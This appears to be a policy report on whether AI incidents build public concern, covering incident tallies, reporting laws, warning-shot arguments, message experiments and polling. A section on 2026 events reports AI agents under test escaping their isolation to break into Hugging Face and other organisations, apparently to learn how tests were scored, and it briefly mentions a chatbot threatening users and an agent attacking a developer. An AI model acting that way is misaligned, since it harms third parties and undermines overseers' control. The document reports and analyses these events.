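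Such comparisons show that concern can spread without good evidence, but not that it has done so this time. Unlike radio, social media can bring a child messages from classmates in bed and adjust what it shows her to whatever holds her attention. People were also right to worry about cigarettes before scientists understood how smoking causes cancer. The laws that concern has produced don't prove much about whether it will last, because rules can remain after concern fades. American publishers adopted a code for comics in 1954, and the last of them abandoned it only in 2011, decades after most parents had stopped worrying about comics.

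## Does counting make scattered harms visible? Tallies and incident databases

A parent worried about a teenager's phone sees it every day, but nobody sees that the same AI system has failed ten times in ten cities unless someone collects the reports. News coverage of each failure soon fades. A running tally, a public and regularly updated count or list of incidents of one kind, keeps the earlier cases available when the next one happens. But the total depends heavily on how people count, and researchers have hardly tested whether a tally keeps its readers concerned.

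### From separate reports to a total

To keep a tally, people have to define what counts as an incident, find cases, merge reports of the same case, sort the cases into types and publish a total. Of these steps, the definition usually makes the most difference.

The Gun Violence Archive finds shootings by scraping news and police reports, according to a speaker in a webinar run by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Researchers at New York's Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) keep a much shorter list of public mass shootings. They review news alerts every week, add a case only if at least three researchers agree that it qualifies, and trust police and court records over press coverage. They counted 20 cases in 2025.

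Finding AI failures is harder because many leave no police report, and automated monitoring doesn't catch them all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive modelled on aviation safety records, groups reports of the same event into a single incident. In March 2025 it held 4,743 reports of 962 incidents, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). One incident had 58 reports, while others had only one. Counting reports instead of incidents would have made the total about five times as large and given the most weight to whatever the press found most interesting.

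Nobody has settled how to merge recurring faults. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a fault that recurs a thousand times is one incident or a thousand. Classifying incidents is no easier. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same case differently, but its editors have not applied any of them to every incident. Schemes also go out of date. One that sorted incidents by technology and predated the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, would now put most of them under "other".

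### How many mass shootings were there in 2023?

Scholars at the Rockefeller Institute of Government compared five American tallies for the same year. The figure for the database kept by the Associated Press, USA Today and Northeastern University leaves out killings with other weapons.

| Tally | What it counts | Total for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun Violence Archive | Four or more people shot, whether or not they die | 659 |
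| AP, USA Today and Northeastern | Four or more people killed | 39 |
| Rockefeller Institute researchers | Public attacks on several random or symbolic victims, excluding gang violence and terrorism | 16 |
| Mother Jones | Three or more people killed in public | 12 |
| The Violence Project | Four or more people killed in public | 8 |

The largest total is more than 80 times the smallest because the lists cover different kinds of shootings, not because any of the totals is a mistake. The Gun Violence Archive includes fights outside bars and murders at home, while the shorter lists concentrate on attacks like the one at Columbine High School in 1999. The gap is much narrower for deaths. Based on the average number of deaths per incident, about 725 people died in the Gun Violence Archive's cases and about 200 in the AP database's, a ratio of less than 4 to 1, compared with 17 to 1 for incidents.

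Whether an attack meets a minimum number of deaths can depend on the ammunition or the distance to a trauma centre, so the threshold is less objective than it looks. In 1998, a gunman killed two students at Thurston High School in Oregon and 25 other people were injured, but three of the five tallies exclude the attack because too few people died. If ambulances got faster, such a count would fall even if the number of attacks did not. Changing the threshold can also create a false trend. The database that Mother Jones (2012) first published for the years 1982 to 2012 lowered its minimum from four deaths to three for cases from January 2013, so a rise after 2012 may come partly from the new rule.

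The tallies also moved in different directions in 2025. The Gun Violence Archive counted 407 mass shootings, down from the 503 that FOX 10 Phoenix's *America has already seen more than 300 mass shootings in 2025* (2025) gives for 2024. Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025) reported that the AP database had 17 mass killings by early December, fewer than in any year since its records begin in 2006. But the FBI's count of "active shooter" incidents, in which someone is trying to kill people with a gun, rose from 24 to 34, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026). The FBI sets no minimum number of victims, and USAFacts' *How many active shooter incidents occur in the US?* notes that only 23 percent of such incidents in the last five years met the federal threshold of three deaths for a "mass killing".

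In August 2025 an attacker fired into a church in Minneapolis during a school prayer service, killing two children and injuring more than 20 people. The attack meets the Gun Violence Archive's definition, but ASIS International's *2025 U.S. Mass Killings Decrease, But Don’t Expect a Permanent Downward Trend* (2025) explains that the AP database leaves it out because too few people died. The FBI's list also omits it, although Riedman calls it the worst school shooting of the year in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*.

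Small totals also vary a lot from year to year, and reporters can describe the same change differently. In December 2025, ASIS International put the fall in mass killings since 2024 at about 24 percent, while Axios said they had fallen by more than half compared with the same point a year earlier. Both used the AP database's total of 17. Even the larger counts are provisional. Boschma and colleagues gave the Gun Violence Archive's total for 2025 as 408 in January 2026 and as 407 in July.

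### Three databases of AI incidents

AI incidents are harder to define than shootings because no single type of injury, like a bullet wound, identifies them. The three best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

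| Collection | Scope | Sources | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | News reports that the public submits and editors review | Included |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Reputable news media | Outside its definition of an incident |
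| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Public reports that editors review | Included |

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, report that the AIAAIC Repository held 905 incidents and the AI Incident Database 657 on 5 May 2024. Their comparison did not cover the OECD monitor. Both collections have surely grown since May 2024. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite entry 1375 in the AI Incident Database, which suggests well over a thousand incidents, although editors may have skipped some numbers.

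The AIAAIC Repository was larger in 2024 partly because its scope is wider. Its entries include Adobe training its image generator on competitors' pictures and scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. Agarwal and Nene doubt that the journal case would meet the OECD's definition.

AI incident databases draw on narrow sources. In May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. *The Guardian* supplied the most reports, and American and British outlets dominated the list of leading sources. In the AIAAIC Repository, 47 percent of the cases concerned the United States alone and 2.3 percent India. Some of that difference must be real, because American companies build and use so much AI. But an Indian farmer who loses a benefit to a faulty algorithm is also less likely to appear in a newspaper that the main submitters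 read.

Editors also depend on people making a failure visible. Shaffer Shane's *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (2023) describes how a Twitter user did this in September 2020 by posting two very tall images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Both times, Twitter's cropping algorithm chose McConnell for the preview. Thousands of people could repeat the test, some with characters from *The Simpsons*, and Twitter soon abandoned the algorithm, which had been biased before anyone tweeted about it. Failures that can be shown in a screenshot therefore have a better chance of entering a tally than failures like a credit model's rejection of good applicants who never learn why.

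A narrow list can avoid some of these problems. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, usually citations of judgments that do not exist. The entries are unusually reliable because anyone can check whether a judgment exists, and a court has normally dealt with the matter in a public decision. But the list misses every invented citation that no judge or opposing lawyer noticed.

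### Why a total can rise

The number of incidents in a tally is the product of how much people use the technology, how often use leads to harm, and what share of the harm somebody records. A rise in the total could come from any of these, as this invented chatbot example shows.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harmful incidents per million users | 10 | 8 |
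| Harmful incidents | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Share recorded | 5% | 10% |
| Incidents in the tally | 50 | 240 |

The tally has nearly quintupled, while actual harm has grown to only 2.4 times its earlier level and harm per user has fallen by 20 percent. A campaigner could truthfully quote the tally, and the company the rate per user, but someone deciding how many crisis counsellors to hire should use the actual total of 2,400.

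For most AI incidents, only the last row of such a table is public. The AI Incident Database grew by 305 incidents between May 2024 and March 2025, about one a day, but nobody can divide that by the number of times people used AI. Some of the additions may also be old incidents that submitters had only just found. Because the total includes every incident since the archive began, it would keep rising or stay level even if AI became almost harmless. A yearly count by date of incident would be more informative, but it would drop if a busy editor left. One person had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024.

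Complaints about Toyotas surged after one famous crash, and publicity could similarly increase reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage people to submit more reports. This is a sensible way to find hidden cases, but it makes growth in the total harder to interpret.

### What readers do with a tally

The most direct evidence comes from *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023), a study of students on a graduate-level course about AI and society. In an 80-minute class, each student looked through a page of ten incidents and chose one to analyse. They then worked in teams of four to find an incident missing from the database and submit it. Students answered one questionnaire before the class and another within three days afterwards.

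Two-thirds of the students said the database made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it made them less motivated. Before the class, most named fairness or safety as the most urgent value for AI. Afterwards, more chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the many self-driving car accidents and cases of data misuse in the database caused this shift. If so, the editors' sources affect what readers worry about as well as how much.

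Only 30 students completed both questionnaires, and there was no control group. The students had chosen a course on the harms of technology, and two of the researchers helped teach it, so students may have felt they should be enthusiastic. More importantly here, the class did not isolate the effect of counting. Students read individual stories, and might have reacted the same way to ten newspaper articles without a database. Most said they would return to the database occasionally or often, but nobody checked whether they did.

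Three days is also too short to test lasting concern. A proper test would give one group the stories with a running total, give another the same stories without it, and question both groups again after six months or a year. It would also need participants who had not signed up for a course on the subject.

The evidence from outside the classroom is mixed. Official counts of opioid deaths let specialists recognise an epidemic, but television largely ignored it for years. When mass killings fell, the manager of the AP database wrote in USA Today (*There’s no mass shooting epidemic, but fear epidemic is real*) that the news might surprise many Americans. If he is right, fear of shootings does not closely follow the tally, at least when the tally falls.

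Being listed does not put much pressure on companies either. Richards and colleagues found that only 48 of the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database had a tagged official response, although editors began tagging responses only in 2023. Incidents with a known company to blame were no more likely to get a substantial response. The strongest demands for new laws followed deepfakes, many of which had no known maker. The database did make it possible to search for incidents that one would expect to cause an outcry but that passed almost without comment, which no one can find by following the news.

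### Laws that look at one incident at a time

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report incidents, and these reports could supply cases that never reach the press. But Gomez and colleagues, who assessed the rules as of April 2026, found that under the main AI laws each incident tends to be judged separately.

Their clearest example is SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that "a single incident" will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. SB 53 has no rule for adding incidents together, so a fault that killed 60 people in 60 separate accidents, as defective car parts usually do, would not meet this threshold. Other clauses might still cover some of the deaths,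 such as those that follow a developer's loss of control over a model. New York has adopted the same definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

The EU's AI Act has a lower bar, since one death can be a "serious incident", which a company must report within ten days. It too lacks a working method for detecting patterns among lesser harms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, has one. It requires a firm to add together computer incidents that share a root cause. One of DORA's thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. Suppose the same faulty update causes four outages, each affecting 30,000 different clients. None passes the threshold alone, but together they affect 120,000 clients.

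Gomez and colleagues built a similar rule into a checklist and tried it on ten cases. In two of them, each harm was slight compared with the total. In one, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated sexualised images of people who had not consented, including children. At the peak they made about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale. Yet the AI Incident Database lists the whole episode under one number, as it does the case of an AI agent that publicly attacked one software developer for rejecting its code.

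The other case has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. One troubled conversation would rarely count as an incident, but together these users would fill a large city. The estimate does not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because some of any 700 million people would show such signs in a given week whether or not they used a chatbot, and it cannot separate those whom ChatGPT made worse from those who talked to it while ill.

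Adding up the cases does not settle how serious they are. Gomez and colleagues say the Grok images reach level 4 or 5 in aggregate, but also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. The scale did not cover distress or loss of dignity well. The team was testing its own checklist on only ten cases, and other assessors might have scored them differently.

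For continuing harms like the distress among ChatGPT users, they recommend watching the rate instead of waiting for an incident. Banks already do this with fraud. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI looked for signs of psychosis, while Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations. Anthropic found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000, but it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

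A tolerance has to be fixed to an early baseline, or it will shift with the harm, as people's expectations do. If a regulator acts only when the rate rises by more than 10 percent in a year, a harm that grows by 9 percent a year will nearly double in eight years without setting off an alarm. The proposal by Gomez and colleagues includes a second alarm for sustained increases, which would detect this growth if it covered a long enough period. For now, the companies hold most of the data needed for either alarm, and they have the least reason to publish it.

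## Should AI policy wait for a warning shot?

AI companies hold most of the evidence about everyday AI harms, so it may seem that governments would act only after a warning shot that is short of catastrophe but too public to hide.

At least one AI executive apparently expects governments to wait for a warning shot. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the head of an AI company told him governments won't step in until there is "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered that the best case, because the alternative was that governments would never step in. Russell told the Indian broadcaster NDTV much the same story. NDTV presents the prediction as Russell's own, but in its quotes he attributes it to the executive, whom he doesn't name.

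The remark is second-hand, and it suits the person who made it, since a company can keep building while it waits for governments to act. Russell takes such remarks as a signal that governments need to step in. A person can believe that governments will wait for a disaster and still think that they shouldn't.

Some people make a better argument for waiting. They think AI researchers need real failures to study, just as engineers made flying safe partly by investigating crashes, because researchers cannot foresee every problem in a laboratory. That may well be true of accidents that people can survive and investigate. But waiting doesn't help with a first failure too large to recover from, which is what most worries the people who want governments to act early.

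### Eight conditions for an effective warning shot

Some advocates of an immediate halt to work on more powerful AI list eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what we know now |
| Timely | It happens while governments can still prevent something worse |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
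| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed |
| Attribution | People think AI caused it, whether or not it did |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development |
| Available response | A workable policy and well-placed advocates are ready |

Several of these conditions resemble Birkland's for a focusing event. Attribution and backlash matter more for AI disasters, because people could respond to one without blaming AI or wanting less of it.

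One test case is a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down something people depend on, such as power or fuel. It rates well on likelihood and timing. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, before capable AI agents existed, and AI agents have since done most of the work in some real break-ins. But defenders might get the best AI first and fix security flaws, and criminals may decide that holding a power grid to ransom attracts too much police attention.

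Such an attack could also make a strong impression. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The hackers never accessed the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated but ended within hours, and few people outside the security field remember it.

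Cyberattacks are less certain to be sudden or surprising. If they become slightly more frequent and damaging each year, people may get used to them, as Twitter users did to unusual temperatures. Experts have also warned of cyberattacks, and films have depicted them, for so long that another attack would surprise few people unless the damage was exceptional or AI did something that nobody thought it could do.

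Investigators could probably show that AI was involved, because an agent changes code faster than a person can, and the company that runs the model may find the attacker's sessions in its records. Backlash is the most doubtful condition. AI companies can argue that the attack is a reason to build more, because defenders need the same capabilities. If a hostile government was responsible, people will probably be angry at that government. The advocates did not assess the last condition case by case, because it depends little on the type of event.

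Other possible warning shots fail in other ways. An AI-assisted pandemic would be terrifying, but scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped someone make a virus would be even harder. Armed robots have advanced in steps, from police drones that drop tear gas to assaults by unmanned vehicles in Ukraine, and no step has caused worldwide alarm. The advocates conclude that an adequate warning shot may never come, so governments should act now.

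A list of eight conditions can make an effective warning shot seem less likely than it is. If an event had an 80 percent chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it would have only a 17 percent chance of meeting all eight. With five such events, the chance that at least one would meet them all is about 60 percent, provided that the early ones don't dull the response to the later ones. The conditions also overlap, since a sudden disaster is more likely to be visceral, and an event may lead to reform without meeting them all. The Port Arthur massacre did so, for example, although a state premier had spoken of such an event years before.

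The advocates also set a high standard for success. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If a disaster led only to compulsory safety testing, they would consider that response a failure, though many other people would call it progress.

### Warnings from weaker systems

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason not to wait. It argues that a superintelligent AI that wanted to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people time to shut it down. A warning would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might ask to move faster to build better defences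 against pandemics.

Some people expect warning shots to come from weaker AI systems. They think flawed AI will try something harmful and fail, perhaps several times, before a more capable system could succeed, and that these failures will frighten governments into cooperating.

A failed attempt is easy to dismiss. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened several users. It had no means of carrying out its threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft changed the software. NASA similarly discounted the O-ring damage found on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. People who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot seldom specify what would count as one, so they can always dismiss the latest incident as a bug.

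### Do leaders need a disaster?

Other people who fear extinction from AI doubt that a disaster is necessary. They say concern has been growing for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. They also think job losses could create the political will to stop AI even if no system ever escaped human control. In their view, most people haven't paid attention yet, and public statements or less harmful incidents can change that.

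They add that politicians have a personal stake. A president can wait for a public outcry before acting on oil spills or school shootings, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the president too. Leaders who recognized this should take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one.

The nuclear example is less encouraging than it sounds, because the American government responded to the danger by building the bomb, partly because it feared Germany would build one first. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but never agreed on the terms. Fear for their own lives may lead politicians to slow AI down or to race to build it. The argument also applies only to leaders who already believe that AI could kill them, and many people want a warning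 shot because most leaders don't seem to believe this.

Fiction might persuade some people without a real disaster. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that made an issue more important to the public. But they think it worked because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. People have no such memories of an AI disaster.

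### Who would recognise a warning shot?

Some organisers who campaign for a pause in AI development object to waiting because they think people learn from a disaster only if they are ready to interpret it. They see the hope for a warning shot as a fantasy of being rescued from the work of persuading people.

Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients because it decides they would be better off dead. News of the deaths would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on a different one or lost interest, and some might have started arguing about end-of-life care.

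The release of ChatGPT in 2022 was not a disaster, but it alarmed a few people who had thought for years about what it would mean if a machine could hold a conversation. Most users had no such expectations and just found it impressive or useful. The organisers therefore want to teach the public the general view that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety and oversight, as well as particular scenarios. Someone who has learned one scenario may take it for a prediction and fail to recognise a different disaster.

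Aviation security and the Toyota recalls support this position, because in both cases earlier work helped officials respond to a later disaster. Preparation probably matters even more for AI than it did for guns, because the cause of an AI disaster could stay hidden or disputed for months.

The organisers' advice can be compatible with the condition that a warning shot be unexpected. People who have heard the warnings will be less surprised, but they can be shocked by the event and still know what it means. Families who live below a dam may have practised the evacuation many times, and the siren will still frighten them.

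### Two tests of what moves people

Campaigners need a subject that people will listen to if they are to prepare the public. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, argue that human extinction is the wrong subject. They say people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover.

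A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the person chose the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

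Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, it was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, which shows how much a theme's rank can depend on the wording of three sentences.

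A forced choice like this ranks some message first even if none of them would get anyone to act. The researchers' own focus groups give reason to doubt that the winning message would. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Pessimism about AI's effect on work was widespread, yet AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in these countries.

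Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action in a preregistered trial published in March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then scored each harm by how willing its readers were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scale appears to be relative, with the top harm set at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers would act.

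By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated preference, but signing takes seconds, and the overall figure does not show which harm persuaded people to sign. The news also affected the answers, with more people writing about children's safety when the scandal over Grok's sexualised images was at its height.

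Extinction came last in both tests, although they used different methods in different countries. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages, so nobody knows how they would have done there.

Social Change Lab had itself warned, in a funding proposal on Manifund, that messages that work in an experiment may not mobilise people outside it. People can also be wrong about what will motivate them. LSE reports that in one climate campaign, people told researchers that a gentle, polite message would motivate them, but urgent messages that told people what to do worked better when the researchers tried different messages on 350,000 people. Groups that want to mobilise the public ran both AI tests, and neither test followed people for long enough to measure lasting concern.

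### Would concern about jobs or children reduce the risk of catastrophe?

Even if everyday harms mobilise more people, the resulting laws may do nothing about extreme risks. An age limit for companion chatbots protects children but doesn't stop a company from training a more dangerous model. Workers who fear for their jobs may get retraining, and a town that blocks a data centre may only push it into the next county. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay hostile to the Trump administration, describes a federal plan from March 2026 that included some provisions on child safety and electricity prices. The same plan encouraged rapid data centre construction and sought to override state AI laws, which suggests that a government can respond to the public's most common complaints while speeding up AI development.

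Trippenbach and colleagues reply that worry about everyday harms would make AI matter more to voters and create what they call "policy demand" for broader measures. British law is a partial precedent. The death of Molly Russell drew attention to what Instagram recommended to one teenager, but the Online Safety Act of 2023 gave a regulator power over many platforms and kinds of content. The government has since added offences and extended the law to AI chatbots. But these additions all concern harm to people online, and none limits how powerful an AI system a company may build.

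Campaigners also point to the climate movement, which, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, made a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. By contrast, Social Change Lab complains in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests against particular AI harms remain "disparate and localized". But traffic pollution and global warming share a source, so burning less petrol reduces both. A chatbot that encourages self-harm and a system that escapes human control may have less in common, and fixing one may do little about the other.

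The case for starting with everyday harms is strongest when the remedy would also address catastrophic risks. A regulator that can inspect a company's models, demand incident reports and stop a release could use those powers against an unsafe companion chatbot or a system that helps people make weapons. Campaigners who start from everyday harms could ask for these powers instead of a ban on one product, though their supporters might still stop campaigning once that product is safe.

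It is also unclear whether worry about one kind of harm spreads to the other. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. So campaigners who talk about extinction probably don't distract people from present problems. But the strategy of starting with everyday harms depends on those worries leading to worry about catastrophe, so that a parent who worries about chatbots comes to worry about superintelligence. The two message tests did not establish that this happens.

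### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The objection also assumes that everyday harms and catastrophe are separate problems. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions this by distinguishing two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

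Those disruptions include problems that researchers usually classify as social or ethical, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, AI-assisted cyberattacks and job losses from automation. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, a law against one of them also slightly reduces the risk of catastrophe, and the objection to starting with everyday harms is much weaker. If the decisive hypothesis is right, the objection still applies. Each hypothesis could be true of different dangers. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so a government cannot yet use the accumulative hypothesis to judge how close collapse is or which small harms matter most.

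The distinction is about how a catastrophe happens, which is a separate question from how concern forms. One shocking event could make people worry about the slow erosion of democracy, and years of small AI failures could make them worry about a sudden takeover. The word "trigger" can also cause confusion. The Saylor crash was a trigger because it drew attention to earlier failures that Toyota could still fix. In Kasirzadeh's account, the triggering event brings about the collapse itself, so a government that waited for one would act too late.

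## Have the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 built concern?

The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 were all smaller than disasters like the Port Arthur massacre or the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but there were enough of them to test whether a series of harms can raise concern. In some, chatbots and image generators harmed their users or other people. In others, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got into computer systems without authorisation.

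### Harm to users and the public

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of intense conversations with its chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. More families sued OpenAI that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlements left open how far the chatbot had contributed to the deaths.

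The Grok scandal came at the turn of the year, when users used the chatbot to make sexualised images from ordinary photographs of women and children and posted many of them on the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted the feature within weeks.

No case of AI fraud has caused a comparable scandal. In mid-2025 an impostor imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers, but families who lose their savings to a cloned voice seldom make the national news. People still know about the danger. In June 2026 Britain's statistics office found that 63 percent of adults saw a higher chance of cybercrime as a negative effect of AI, and 81 percent named the difficulty of telling whether news is fake (ONS, 2026).

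### Break-ins by AI agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test would be scored.

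On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. The Insider's *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе* quotes the investor Stepan Gershuni as saying that Google has had similar cases.

The known victims of these break-ins were organisations. By Slovic's reasoning, the incidents should still have caused alarm out of proportion to the damage, as Three Mile Island did, because they seemed to show that developers could lose control of their own systems.

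### What Americans thought before the breach

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then rose to 52 percent by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in the three surveys since. The latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

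No AI disaster accompanied the jump in concern. ChatGPT had come out less than three weeks before the December 2022 survey ended, so many people had barely heard of it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Whatever caused it, the increase has lasted for three years. The lawsuits against OpenAI and the Grok scandal came later and hardly moved the figure.

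Other questions did show a rise shortly before the breach. The share of Americans who said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2025) to 55 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a smaller rise in the share who think AI does more harm than good, from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. But that share was 40 percent in 2023, so Gallup's series looks more like a return to an earlier level than a steady build-up. The article doesn't give interview dates, so the 2026 poll could have been taken before or after July.

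Poll results differ partly because the polls offer different answer options. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five recent surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when they can. All five still found more negative views than positive ones, so the wording affects the size of the gap more than its direction.

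### Did opinion jump after July?

Quinnipiac University's polls offer the best comparison of opinion before and after the breach. In the poll released on 30 September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as little changed from March. The question may be a poor test of concern, though, because someone could find a swarm of hacking agents frightening and still not expect it to affect their daily life.

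YouGov's questions about the pace of AI development measure worry more directly. In May, 71 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it too slow (YouGov (2026) calls the majority bipartisan, with 68 percent of Republicans agreeing). Among people who chose one of those three answers, the split was the same in a poll that began on 25 July, nine days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The reported share who said too fast was lower in July, at 63 percent (YouGov, 2026), but the three answers add up to only 89 percent that month, compared with 100 in May, so the July poll probably counted people who weren't sure.

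The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a later Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September. In that poll, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest since the question began in March. If the August sample was about the same size, this three-point rise could be due to chance, since a difference of nearly four points can arise that way. Even if the rise was real, both polls came after the breach, so whatever caused it probably happened between them.

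Polls about AI causing human extinction ask different questions, so combining their results into one series could misleadingly show a surge or a collapse in concern. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43 percent that November. Quinnipiac's figure for September 2026 was 73 percent, but it asked whether future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction.

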